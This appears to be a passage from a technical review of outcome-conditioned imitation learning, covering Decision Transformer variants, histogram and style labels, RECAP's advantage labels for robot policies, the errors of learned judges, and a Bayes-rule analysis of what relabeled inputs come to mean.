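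In value-based learning, by contrast, the reward for each step must depend only on the current state and action. Rewards based on a goal, or on a set of weights on speed and energy use, meet this requirement. A request for a return of exactly −9 does not, because whether a move that loses 5 points helps depends on how many points the robot has already lost, which isn't part of the state. The designer could add the running total to the state, but for a histogram this would require a count for every bin, and the value function would become harder to learn. Furuta and colleagues conclude that value-based learning suits only final states and best-fitting tasks, while imitation suits all five kinds.

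*Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier, 2026) uses short hand-written programs to label each step of a log with a style, such as "slow" or "fast", based on a window of steps around it. The label depends on steps before and after the current one, so it can't serve as a reward directly. The paper instead uses the probability that, in the log, the window around this state and action had the requested label. The simplest version, which gives a reward of 1 if the recorded step had the requested label and 0 if it didn't, worked about as well as any. Value-based learning can use this as an ordinary reward, but it is an approximation, because under a different policy the same action might fall in a window with a different label.

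To test the trained policies, Petitbois and colleagues ran them and applied the original labeling programs to the result. The table gives the percentage of steps that had the requested style:

| Log | Imitation, no label | Imitation, label of the step itself | Imitation, label from later in the trajectory | Value-based learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing circles, from the starting point | 29.1 | 58.6 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
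| Two-legged runner, one policy per trajectory | 30.0 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 78.0 |
| Two-legged runner, policy changes midway | 30.0 | 52.0 | 31.7 | 78.9 |
| Humanoid, starting upright | 50.0 | 89.1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Humanoid, starting on the ground, style varies | 33.3 | 47.1 | 33.2 | 83.5 |

In the third and fifth rows, imitation with labels from later in the trajectory did about as well as imitation with no label. This is probably because the style changes within a trajectory in these logs, so slow steps often come before fast ones. The label "fast" is then attached to many kinds of actions and is no longer informative. Value-based learning can identify which of those actions led to more fast steps. Imitation can therefore be run with any label, but it may not learn much from it.

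### Reproducing a held-out trajectory

Furuta and colleagues measured success by comparing a histogram from the target trajectory with one from the policy's own runs. They used the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance the contents of one histogram must move to turn it into the other. If the target always runs at speed 2 and the policy always runs at speed 3, the distance is 1.

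They compared CDT with DT, which received the sum of the same feature, and with Meta-BC and FOCAL, which both infer the task from a sample of the target trajectory. Meta-BC learns by imitation, and FOCAL uses a value-based method. Lower numbers are better, but numbers in different rows aren't comparable because the features have different ranges.

| Test | CDT | DT | Meta-BC | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
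| Forward speed of held-out trajectories | 0.347 | 0.387 | 0.699 | 1.147 |
| Three running speeds absent from training | 0.140 | 0.864 | 0.156 | 0.590 |
| Running or backflipping | 1.562 | 2.676 | 1.519 | 2.203 |
| Running, then backflipping | 1.625 | 2.703 | 1.655 | 1.983 |
| Forward speed, shifted targets | 0.898 | 0.914 | – | – |
| Forward speed, invented targets | 1.172 | 1.938 | – | – |

The first test used standard logs from three simulated bodies: a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. For each body, the team held out the five trajectories with the highest returns and five from the middle of the ranking, trained on the rest, and then supplied each held-out trajectory as a target.

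Binning made little difference here. CDT did slightly better than DT on average, but DT did better on the walker, with a distance of 0.115 against 0.129. Furuta and colleagues point out that the policies that produced these logs were all trained to maximize a single reward, so the logs may not be diverse enough to test generalization. If every trajectory runs at a fairly steady speed, the sum already contains most of the histogram's information.

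The simpler label also did well at matching total reward. DT came closer than CDT to the target trajectory's total reward in five of six cases, which is unsurprising, since DT takes total reward as its input. Both fell far short on the best hopper trajectories, which had an average return of about 3,742, compared with 2,615 for CDT and 2,113 for DT.

BDT, which received example trajectories and no named feature, had an average distance of 0.443 on forward speed when its input covered 50 steps, worse than CDT and DT but better than Meta-BC. The distance was 0.631 with 20 steps and 0.598 with 100, so a longer input didn't always help. Another approach, which takes less compute, uses a small network to learn the features and then adds them up. Its best version had a distance of 0.736.

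Binning helped more when there were two features. For a four-legged walker with separate histograms of its speed in two directions, CDT's average distance was 0.521, compared with 0.987 for DT and 0.823 for Meta-BC. DT matched mediocre target trajectories about as well as CDT did, but it also produced mediocre trajectories when the target was one of the best.

### Speeds absent from the log

For a more diverse log, Furuta and colleagues trained the two-legged runner to run at 31 different speeds, from 0.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.1, and recorded 250 trajectories of 200 steps at each. They held out speeds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 as the test. (The main text describes these speeds as absent from training. The appendix mentions holding out only ten trajectories, so it isn't entirely clear that the other recordings at those speeds were left out too.)

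| Requested speed | CDT | DT | Meta-BC | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 1.197 | 0.150 | 0.472 |
| 1.5 | 0.211 | 0.533 | 0.152 | 0.952 |
| 2.5 | 0.149 | 0.861 | 0.167 | 0.346 |

CDT had the best average, though Meta-BC was close behind and did better at 1.5.

In this case, the sum contains enough information to work out the speed, since a total of 100 over 200 steps means an average speed of 0.5. But to do this, the network has to divide the total by the number of steps left, which changes at every step. In a histogram, the speed is the bin that is full. This difference probably explains part of DT's failure, and if so, the form of a label can matter even when two labels contain the same information.

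The test is also easier than it looks, because every held-out speed has recorded neighbors only 0.1 away. A policy that ran accurately at 1.4 whenever the request was 1.5 would have a distance of about 0.1, which is better than CDT's 0.211. The only held-out speed where CDT did better than copying a neighboring speed would have was 0.5. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that requesting an unrecorded speed produces a speed close to it when the log contains similar speeds on both sides.

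### Running, then backflipping

Furuta and colleagues tested whether their method could combine two behaviors. They first trained the two-legged runner to do backflips by adding a reward for vertical speed. They then trained on 500 trajectories of backflipping and 500 of running forward, each 1,000 steps long, with vertical speed as the feature. No trajectory in the log contained both behaviors, so they built a target that did by joining the first 500 steps of a running trajectory to 500 steps of backflipping.

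CDT ran and then did backflips within a single episode. Its distance from the combined target was 1.625, only slightly worse than its 1.562 on targets with one behavior. Meta-BC did about as well, slightly better on the single behaviors and slightly worse on the combination.

DT tended to backflip whatever the target was, possibly because vertical speeds cancel out when added. Their sum is proportional to the net change in height, which is close to zero both for running and for backflips that land at the starting height. The label would then be nearly the same for both behaviors, so summing, unlike in the speed test, loses the information needed to tell them apart.

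The target trajectory determined when CDT switched from running to backflipping. For the second half of the episode, the input was an ordinary backflipping histogram, like thousands in the log. The new parts of the task were responding sensibly to a mixed histogram during the first half and starting to flip from a running position.

### Shifted and invented targets

In an appendix, Furuta and colleagues changed the targets by shifting every speed in the held-out trajectories up or down by as many as three bins. CDT and DT performed almost equally on average, but DT was better on the two-legged runner (1.614 against 1.821, where lower is better). When they shifted rewards instead of speeds, CDT was better on average (0.818 against 0.956), but DT was again very slightly better on the runner.

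They then invented targets by drawing 1,000 speeds at random from one or two bell curves, without checking whether a body could produce them. CDT's lead came almost entirely from the two-legged runner, where its distance from the target was 2.059 and DT's was 4.256. On the other two bodies, the methods were within about 10% of each other. CDT's runs tended to show two peaks when the target had two, which is impressive because no earlier run had produced those targets.

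The team chose both sets of targets to lie within the range of the log. These experiments test new values between recorded ones, new mixtures, and one new sequence. They don't test targets outside that range, such as a running speed of 4 when the log stops at 3, or a somersault when the log contains only running.

### Requests beyond the log

There is little reason to expect imitation to handle requests outside that range. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a target return far above any in the data as a request to extrapolate, and notes that the training objective doesn't constrain how the policy responds. The network will still output an action, as it does for any target return.

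Pei, Zhang and colleagues tested this for returns in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025). They removed the trajectories with the highest returns from logs of the hopper and the walker, then requested a wide range of returns, including some higher than any that remained. DT often missed targets for which the log had few examples. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) also reports that DT's returns don't match the requested ones, which is less favorable than what Chen and colleagues found.

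Pei and colleagues' own method, Doctor, adds a value function as a check. At each step, it draws several target returns close to the requested one, uses the network to generate an action for each, and estimates each action's value. It then takes the action whose value is closest to the requested return. Doctor's returns were closer to the targets than DT's, and on the full walker log, removing the check raised the average error from 12.0 to 28.6.

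The error at each decision is at most ρ + 2ε, where ρ is the gap between the request and the true value of the candidate closest to it, and ε is the largest error in the value estimates. Better estimates reduce ε but not ρ, so they can't make up for a lack of proposed actions with values near the request. When the target is higher than every candidate's value, the method picks the highest-valued candidate, which is sensible but falls short of the request. The method can also miss low targets. In a maze, requests for returns of 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of about 38, 47 and 80.

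An experiment in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) examined a state where the best action was missing from the log. Decision Transformer had limited ability to find that action, while versions that used a value function to adjust the action could choose actions outside the data. These results suggest that going beyond recorded behavior requires more than a richer label.

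### Learned labels and combined outcomes

CDT requires someone to choose a feature with few dimensions and supply a whole target distribution. *Skill Decision Transformer* (Sudhakaran and Risi, 2023) uses a network to sort states into a small number of learned categories, called skills, and uses the histogram of future categories as the label. The categories change as the network learns, so the method relabels the entire log before every round of training. The trained policy could roughly reproduce an unusual maze route that included a loop.

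But without rewards, training doesn't indicate which skill is useful. Sudhakaran and Risi ran every skill in the environment and reported the best one. On a small maze it scored 100, against 59 for DT. On two versions of a larger maze it scored 13 and 0, while a standard value-based method scored 71 and 70.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization*, go back to sums but change where the label comes from. Their label is a discounted sum of many features at once, ψ = Σ γᵗ⁻¹ φ(sₜ). One network learns which values of ψ are possible from each state, and a second learns which action leads to a given ψ. For a step from s to s′, the label is

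φ(s) + γψ′,

where ψ′ is an outcome that the first network considers possible from s′. It needn't be the outcome that followed in the recording, which makes stitching possible.

To test this, Zhu and colleagues used logs in which a robot arm completes either the first or the second half of a task, such as grasping or placing an object, but never both. Their method scored between 40 and 66 on three such tasks, and DT scored 0 on all of them. DT always takes its label from a single trajectory, and no trajectory contained the full task. In the backflipping test, a person had joined the two halves in advance.

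Their method also restricts requests to outcomes whose estimated probability from the current state is above a threshold. It searches for the most valuable ψ only among these, so the policy doesn't receive unsupported requests. The range of requests therefore depends on how well the first network has learned what is possible. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a skewed log can make the resulting policy worse. They prove their guarantees only for deterministic environments, although the method also worked on maze data recorded with random noise in the actions.

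## Labels produced by a learned judge in robot policies

No simple formula can determine from camera images whether a robot is folding a shirt well. A person can judge at the end whether the shirt is folded, but that judgment doesn't show which of the robot's thousands of small steps helped. Several robotics teams now train a second network to predict scores for the steps, label the recorded steps with those predictions, and train the policy on the labeled data.

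The main example is π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model that the company Physical Intelligence trains with a procedure called RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π∗0.6*, 2025). The company's announcement (Physical Intelligence, *π∗0.6*, 2025) gives an example of a mistake whose effect appears only later. A robot making espresso grips the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the ground coffee) at a bad angle, and then struggles to fit it into the machine.

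### Scoring an action by its advantage

Generalized Hindsight used the advantage of a whole trajectory. RECAP applies the same idea to a single action:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

where Q is the action-value function and V(s) is the expected return before anyone knows which action comes next. Both assume that the behavior policy chooses the later actions.

RECAP estimates the advantage from one recording. Each step costs 1 point, finishing successfully costs nothing, and failing costs a large penalty. If failure is unlikely, V(s) is therefore roughly minus the number of steps still needed. The estimate is

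Aₜ = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(sₜ₊ₙ) − V(sₜ),

with n = 50, or about one second of movement. Suppose the value network looks at a half-folded shirt and predicts 600 more steps, so V = −600. The software labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a cutoff, here +10:

| The next 50 steps | V before | V after | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot folds a sleeve quickly | −600 | −500 | −50 − 500 + 600 = +50 | Positive |
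| The robot works at its usual pace | −600 | −550 | 0 | Negative |
| The robot drops the shirt | −600 | −700 | −150 | Negative |
| A person takes over and picks up the shirt | −700 | −660 | −10 | Positive |

The second row shows that a "negative" label doesn't have to mean the behavior was bad. The last row is labeled positive despite its score because RECAP marks every human correction as positive. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct the robot well, but add that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

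V after the 50 steps is a prediction from many episodes, so a good action can get a positive label even if its own episode later failed. (A stroke of luck within the 50 steps raises the score too.)

### The RECAP loop

Physical Intelligence first trains a general value network and policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each new task, the team fine-tunes the policy on demonstrations of that task, all marked positive, and then goes through these steps one or more times:

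1. Run the policy on real robots. People judge whether each episode succeeded, and in some episodes an operator takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake.
2. Train the value network on all the demonstrations, attempts and corrections for the task. It learns to predict the return that followed each moment.
3. Compute the advantage of every action and label it. The team usually sets the cutoff so that about 40% of the robot's latest attempts count as positive.
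4. Train the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input. Leave the text out 30% of the time, so that the policy also learns to act without it.
5. In use, always enter "Advantage: positive".

This is outcome-conditioned imitation, with the judge's label as the outcome. Each round also relabels the old recordings, because the value network and the cutoff have changed. The wording of the labels in the input stays the same, but the standard for assigning them changes, so an action labeled positive in the first round may be labeled negative in the second.

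### Why requesting "positive" can improve on the log

Suppose the log contains 100 attempts at one situation. The robot pulled the sleeve left in 60 of them and right in 40, and the judge marked 12 of the left pulls and 24 of the right pulls as positive. A policy that copies the log pulls right 40% of the time. Given the positive label, it pulls right 24 times out of 36, or 67% of the time. In general,

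π(a|s,positive) = β(a|s) · p(positive|s,a) / p(positive|s).

Amin and colleagues cite a proof that a policy of this form does at least as well as the behavior policy. The proof uses the true advantages, which RECAP only estimates.

The software can strengthen the preference by raising p(positive|s,a) to a power above 1 and rescaling. With a power of 2, the robot in the example pulls right 86% of the time. High powers can make the robot move too aggressively, so the team relies mainly on the cutoff. For T-shirts and shorts, where imitating good demonstrations gave a reliable but slow policy, the team marked only about 10% of the data as positive.

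### Espresso, laundry and boxes

Amin and colleagues compared the final policies with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it increases with both speed and reliability.

| Task | Time limit | Effect of training on robot experience |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Throughput rose by 50% over two rounds |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 s | Throughput more than doubled, and failures fell by about half |
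| Make a double espresso | 200 s | Throughput more than doubled, and failures fell by about half |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | Throughput fell after one round and had doubled after two |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the button-up shirt. The robots also worked for long stretches, including more than two hours of folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home.

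These gains come from new data and, on most tasks, human corrections, as well as from the labels. A comparison on T-shirts and shorts better isolates the effect of the labels because two other training methods used the same robot data. Advantage-weighted regression also uses the judge's scores, but gives low-scoring actions less weight instead of marking them as negative. PPO directly raises the probability of high-scoring actions. Neither method improved much on the policy trained only on demonstrations, and advantage-weighted regression produced a much slower policy.

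In another test, the team changed what counted as success, and so changed which actions deserved a positive label. The shirt had to end up with its collar centered and facing up, and it started in a position from which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The main text presents this as learning without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the experiment, so it isn't clear how much of the result came from the labels alone.

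Other teams set different standards for a "positive" label, so asking a policy for "positive" behavior means something slightly different in each system. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, trains a separate judge for each task and marks the top 30% of frames as positive. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses RECAP's labels for humanoid robots in shops and keeps the rule that corrections are always positive. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) trains its judge on successes and failures, but its policy only on successes.

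### Mistakes and recoveries in the same episode

A recording often contains both a mistake and its repair. A policy that copies the whole recording may learn to make the mistake before repairing it. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) added such recordings without labels to the training data for folding a towel, and success fell from 40% to 0%.

Their method first trains the policy on demonstrations and on the repairs alone, cut out as separate episodes. It then trains on the full recordings, with a number between 0 and 1 as the label:

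| Part of the log | Label |
|---|---|
| Successful episode | 1 |
| Mistake that leads to a recovery | 0 |
| Recovery | 1 |
| Step t of a failed episode with T steps | V · (1 − t/T)³ |

In use, the label is always 1. Only the last row needs a learned judge. V is a network's estimate of how closely the failed episode resembles successful ones, based on comparing the video with the written instruction. If V is 0.6, the label starts at 0.6, drops to 0.075 halfway through and is almost 0 near the end. The decay gives higher labels to useful early movements, such as reaching for the towel, but it relies on mistakes happening late in the episode. The bad grip on the portafilter would get a higher label than the later failed insertion.

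Liufu and colleagues tested the policies on real robots while a person disturbed each attempt once, for example by making an object slip. Operators didn't know which policy they were testing. With 50 recovery recordings per task, the full method succeeded in 30% of disturbed attempts across four tasks, compared with 37.5% for the first stage alone, which used no value labels. The team concludes that mistakes and recoveries were too sparse at that scale for the labels to help.

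With four times as many recovery recordings, adding labels to the full training set raised success on disturbed towel folding from 2 of 10 attempts to 7 of 10. In another towel test, changing the policy's label input from 1 to 0, which stands for low-value behavior, lowered success from 22 of 30 attempts to 14 of 30. The label therefore affected what the policy did, though the policy still often folded the towel when the input was 0.

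RePO-VLA performed about as well as RECAP's labeling method in a comparison that used twice the original amount of recovery data. Across two tasks, RePO-VLA succeeded in 65% of disturbed attempts and RECAP in 60%. Without disturbances, RePO-VLA succeeded in 70% and RECAP in 75%. The two methods also learned from different recordings, so the result is weak evidence about which labels are better.

### Predicting the label directly

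RECAP's label depends on the difference between two predictions, so small errors can flip it. If the first prediction is 20 steps too optimistic and the second 20 steps too pessimistic, an advantage of +30 becomes −10. ALIGN (Wang et al.) avoids the subtraction by training a network to output the label directly from two video frames.

The training pairs come from ordinary demonstrations. A pair is positive if the second frame comes more than 30 frames after the first, and negative otherwise. To label a step in the log, the software gives the network the current frame and the one from 50 frames earlier. A positive label means the last 50 frames look like more than 30 frames of normal progress. The training pairs don't mark which actions were good, and the label describes the movement before an action, not its consequences.

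The team checked the labels on 250 separate recordings for each of two tasks, stacking bowls and hanging a key. Annotators marked where deliberate retries and failures began. The 20 frames after the start of a retry and the 30 after the start of a failure counted as negative, and all others as positive. In the table, precision is the share of positive labels that matched the annotation, and recall is the share of truly positive frames that got a positive label. The last column shows the success rate of policies trained with each set of labels, given as text.

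| Task and labels | Precision | Recall | Robot success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowls, RECAP-style | 98.1% | 71.1% | 15 of 30 |
| Bowls, ALIGN | 97.7% | 79.2% | 21 of 30 |
| Key, RECAP-style | 91.4% | 85.8% | 8 of 30 |
| Key, ALIGN | 90.7% | 89.1% | 12 of 30 |

ALIGN's labels kept more of the useful frames, but its positive labels were no more reliable. Only short stretches after a mistake count as negative, so a network that labeled every frame positive would probably have high precision too. The share of bad frames labeled positive would be more informative than precision.

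Better labels help only if the policy responds to them. ALIGN feeds the label into every layer of the network that computes the robot's movements. With the labels unchanged, this raised success from 21 to 27 of 30 attempts on the bowls, and from 12 to 17 on the key. To measure the response directly, the team changed only the label and recorded how the predicted movement changed. Their score is

B / (B + W),

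where B is how much the average change differs between labels and W is how much the change varies between situations for the same label. It is close to 1 if each label shifts the movement in a consistent way. Across six ways of supplying the label, the score had a correlation of more than 0.9 with success on both tasks, although six points are few.

In an experiment on opening a wardrobe door, most of the benefit came from identifying the bad frames. With 50 attempts per policy, training on all the data without labels gave a success rate of 34%. Deleting the 5.7% of frames that ALIGN's judge marked negative raised it to 76%, and using the labels as an input raised it to 86%. Deleting frames works well when the judge rejects so few, but it would discard far more data under RECAP, which typically marks most of the robot's attempts as negative.

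### How the judge's errors reach the policy

A policy trained this way learns that "positive" means "what the judge scored highly", whatever the designers intended. Random errors make the label less informative. In the sleeve example, flipping 10% of the labels at random lowers the share of right pulls from 67% to 60%, which is still better than the log's 40%. Consistent errors change what the label means. If the judge mistakes a bad result of pulling left for a good one, and marks 48 of the 60 left pulls as positive, a request for "positive" produces right pulls only 33% of the time, compared with 40% if the policy had ignored the judge.

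Amin and colleagues support their judge with plots of example episodes, in which its predicted value drops when the robot makes a visible mistake. They don't report how often its labels are right. The robots' improvement suggests that the labels were good enough on those tasks, but it doesn't show what errors the labels contained.

Studies of other judges have found consistent errors. Liufu and colleagues tested a judge that estimates a robot's progress through a task. On recordings of failures and recoveries, its estimates sometimes confused the stages of the task, fluctuated while the robot was picking an object up again, or rose after a physical failure. Such errors can lead a policy to copy the robot's mistake and ignore its recovery.

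General-purpose vision-language models make similar errors. *RoboReward* (2026) found that Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above the towel, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer as asked. *FailBench* (2026), which tests judges on 2,197 robot attempts, links their errors to the difficulty of telling physical contact from rough motion. *VLAW* (2026) reports that its judge labeled too many failed attempts as successes when it answered only yes or no. Accepting an attempt as successful only when the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these errors.

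A learned judge's labels can also influence training through rewards, without being an input to the policy. *OGPO* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to decide whether each segment of a failed episode reached its subgoal, then turns the answers into rewards. Wrong answers therefore still affect which actions the policy learns to favor.

A new judge can correct many of these errors using the old recordings, provided the cameras captured the relevant events. If the video shows that the robot dropped the cup, a judge trained on more failures can learn to lower the score at that moment. Designers can also move the cutoff, stop marking every correction as positive, or have people rate old episodes by a stricter standard. After any of these changes, they must retrain the policy.

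RECAP has a partial safeguard because people rate the new attempts in every round. If the judge overrates a movement that makes the robot fail, those failures enter its next training set and lower the value it assigns to the states that led to them. This doesn't catch harm that the raters also miss, such as a fold that looks neat but stretches the fabric.

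## What the relabeled input comes to mean

In the example of the two sleeve pulls, requesting "positive" behavior raised the share of right pulls from 40% to 67%. The same calculation works for any label a designer attaches to a log, whether a goal, a return or a histogram. It gives the policy that outcome-conditioned imitation would learn with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit that policy exactly, so it also gives the limits of what a new label can do.

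### From counting to a formula

Counting gives the policy as a fraction: the visits to state s with action a and outcome z, divided by all visits to s with outcome z. Dividing the top and bottom by the total number of visits to s gives

π(a|s,z) = β(a|s) · P(z|s,a) / P(z|s).

This is Bayes' rule. β(a|s) is how often the behavior policy took action a in state s. P(z|s,a) is how often outcome z followed that action, with the behavior policy also choosing the later actions. P(z|s) is how often z followed from state s, whatever the action. Because P(z|s) is the same for every action, it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive the formula for returns, and *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the version for goals.

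The formula treats a request for z as if z had already happened. It computes how likely the robot is to have taken each action at s, given that the episode passed through s and ended in z. The policy then takes actions with those probabilities.

Two consequences follow. If we average the policy over all labels, weighting each by how often it occurs, we get

Σ P(z|s) · π(a|s,z) = Σ β(a|s) · P(z|s,a) = β(a|s),

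where both sums run over z, because some outcome always follows an action. Labels only divide up the recorded behavior. If one input value makes an action more common than it was in the log, another must make it less common.

The other consequence is a ceiling. P(z|s,a) can't exceed 1, so

π(a|s,z) ≤ β(a|s) / P(z|s).

Conditioning a policy on a label can make a rare action common only if the label is also rare. Suppose the robot took some action in 2% of its visits to a state. A label that applies to half of those visits can raise that share to at most 4%. For the policy to take the action at least half the time, the label must apply to no more than 4% of the visits.

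### A hundred trips through two corridors

In an invented log, a household robot makes 100 trips between two rooms, 60 through corridor A and 40 through corridor B. A designer later computes two labels from the recorded times and battery levels.

| Trips | Through A | Through B | Probability of A, given this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Fast | 45 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Not fast | 15 | 30 | 0.33 |
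| Low energy | 6 | 30 | 0.17 |
| Not low energy | 54 | 10 | 0.84 |

For "fast", the formula gives 0.60 × 0.75 / 0.55 = 0.82. Averaging over "fast" and "not fast" gives 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.33 = 0.60, the share of A in the log.

Suppose the designer trains two policies on this log, labeling each trip 1 or 0. For the first policy, 1 means "fast", and for the second, it means "low energy". When a user enters 1, the first policy takes corridor A with probability 0.82 and the second with probability 0.17. The recorded trips and the input value are the same, and only the labeling function differs.

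The policy doesn't maximize the chance of a fast trip. If three quarters of trips through A and one quarter of trips through B continue to be fast, a request for "fast" produces a fast trip 66% of the time, compared with 55% in the log and 75% if the policy always took A. The policy still takes B sometimes because some of the recorded fast trips went through B. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues prove in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) that ideal conditioning does at least as well on the requested outcome as the behavior policy that produced the log.

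Frans and colleagues get closer to the best choice by raising P(z|s,a) to a power w and rescaling, as RECAP can. With w = 3, the robot in the example would take A 98% of the time and be fast on 74% of its trips. A user can change w after training, because the method trains one network to act both with and without the label and combines the two outputs when it picks an action. On most of 24 simulated goal-reaching tasks, w = 3 had a higher success rate than plain conditioning. The rate rose from 4% to 30% in one giant maze but fell from 46% to 41% in a maze with teleporters.

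A higher power relaxes the limit, but it doesn't change what the label means. In the ideal formula, an action that the behavior policy never took still has zero probability, whatever the power.

### Changes of label that change little or nothing

A designer can't compute a label like "quiet" from a log that contains no sound. Recorded motor speeds might serve as a substitute, but the input would then mean "low motor speed", and a robot could satisfy it while noisily dragging a chair across the floor.

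Even when the designer can compute the right label, it may not change what the robot learns. Suppose they replace "fast" with "fast, and without bumping into anyone". If nobody was in either corridor during the 100 trips, the two labels agree on every trip, so the training data and the trained policy stay the same. The robot will behave no differently when someone steps into corridor A. Value-based learning has the same problem if two reward functions agree on every recorded step.

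When the two labels differ on only a few trips, the stricter one helps only a little. If the robot bumped into someone on one of the 45 fast trips through A, the stricter label applies to the other 44, and the probability of taking A falls from 0.818 to 0.815.

Even labels that have nothing to do with each other can produce the same choice. Say the robot met the owner's cat on 9 of its trips through A and 2 of its trips through B. A policy asked to meet the cat takes A with probability 9/11, or 0.82, just as it does when asked to be fast. Both outcomes are three times as likely in A as in B, and for a given behavior policy this ratio is all that matters to the formula. Someone who watched the robot choose a corridor couldn't tell which request it had received. (They might be able to tell from its choices elsewhere in the house.)

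In the ideal case, relabeling changes which behaviors a user can request only if the new labels group the recorded behavior differently. If the designer doubles every reward, trajectories with equal returns still have equal returns, and a user enters −18 instead of −9 to request the same behavior. Raising only the collision penalty can change the grouping. With a penalty of 5 points, a four-move drive with one collision and a nine-move drive with none both have a return of −9. With a penalty of 50, their returns are −54 and −9, so a user can request one without the other.

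In practice, a network's performance also depends on which numbers are used as labels. *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that a policy for a four-legged robot worked best when its return labels were spread as widely as possible between 0 and 1. Two versions with narrower spreads did significantly worse. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of training a network to distinguish the returns of different actions when the labels are close together.

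### Requests for an outcome that never occurred

If no recorded trip took less than ten seconds, P(z|s) is zero for "under ten seconds", and the formula divides zero by zero. The network's action then depends on how it generalizes, and networks trained on the same log can generalize very differently.

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) tested policies for a simulated two-legged walker by requesting higher returns than any in the log. They compared the Decision Transformer with the simpler network from *RvS*, which reads only the current state and the average reward wanted per remaining step. With a log of mostly low-return trajectories, the *RvS* policy's performance dropped quickly once the requested return passed a point near the best in the log, while the Decision Transformer's held up.

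Nguyen and colleagues suspected that DT was coping with unusual return requests by ignoring them. DT receives the return and the state as separate inputs, so it can learn to give the return little weight. They built a version that combines the two into one input, which makes the return harder to ignore. This version followed the requested return much more closely, and its performance degraded quickly when the requested return went beyond those in the log.

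Their remedy is to take the trajectories with the highest returns, raise the return labels above anything in the log, and train the network to produce the recorded actions anyway. A request for a return higher than any in the log then means "act as in the best trajectories". They also make high-return trajectories more frequent in training. Performance on the locomotion benchmarks rose by 18% for RvS, which used both changes, and by 8% for DT.

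Requests not seen in training don't always lead to worse behavior. In the experiments with the four-legged robot, the robot earned more reward when asked for a return outside the training range than when given no request.

### Averaging, then reweighting

The comparison with the behavior policy can hide a drop in performance. In many systems, the robot was already following requests when it made the recordings, and relabeling replaces those requests with outcomes. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this can make the robot worse at a task than it was before.

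They split outcome-conditioned imitation into two steps. The first mixes together everything the robot did in a state, whatever it had been asked to do:

β(a|s) = Σ p(e|s) · β(a|s,e),

where e is the original request and the sum runs over all requests. The second step reweights this average policy by P(z|s,a)/P(z|s), as in Bayes' rule. Reweighting improves on the average policy. But the average policy may be much worse at a task than the robot was when asked to do that task.

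We can see this in the corridor log by adding an invented history. Suppose the robot had been asked to be fast on 50 trips, and took A on 48 of them. It had been asked to save energy on the other 50, and took A on 12. The totals are still 60 and 40, so the relabeled policy is the one we have already calculated. If each corridor's rates of fast and low-energy trips stay the same, the results are:

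| | Before relabeling | After relabeling | With the repair described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for "fast": takes A | 96% | 82% | 99% |
| Asked for "fast": trip is fast | 73% | 66% | 74% |
| Asked for "low energy": takes A | 24% | 17% | 4% |
| Asked for "low energy": trip uses little energy | 59% | 64% | 72% |

Relabeling made the robot better at saving energy but worse at being fast. It had been nearly perfect at choosing the fast corridor, but averaging mixed in trips it had made with a different goal.

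The paper's example is equally small, with one state, actions along a line, and two equally common tasks. After averaging and reweighting, the policies earn about 13% less reward than the ones that collected the data. Repeating the process can make things worse still. In another example, with three actions and three tasks, repetition led to the best policy for one task but left the other two with worse policies than they started with. A larger network or more data wouldn't help, because the calculations already assume perfect learning.

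Averaging hurts most when different tasks take the robot through the same states but require different actions there. It has no effect if the tasks never share a state, and it can help by pooling the data if the tasks require similar actions in the states they share.

To undo the averaging, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second policy, π_N(a|s), which imitates the log without any label. They then use

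new policy ∝ β(a|s,z) · π(a|s,z) / π_N(a|s).

The fraction isolates the reweighting factor, P(z|s,a)/P(z|s). The new policy applies this factor to the robot's original response to that request instead of to the average response. For "fast" in the corridor log, the factor favors A by three to one, which raises the robot's probability of choosing A from 96% to 99%.

Their proof that this approaches the best policy also requires that training use a trajectory recorded under one request as an example for another only if the trajectory was about equally likely under both. They left this condition out of their main experiments.

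On a set of standard goal-reaching tasks, the repair improved results by a median of only 3%. The gains were larger when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the data. The median improvement was 149% when the recorded robot took a deliberately poor action 95% of the time, and 62% when they restricted the goals to a skewed selection. They suggest that benchmarks may unintentionally make the plain method look better than it is, because their data are unusually even.

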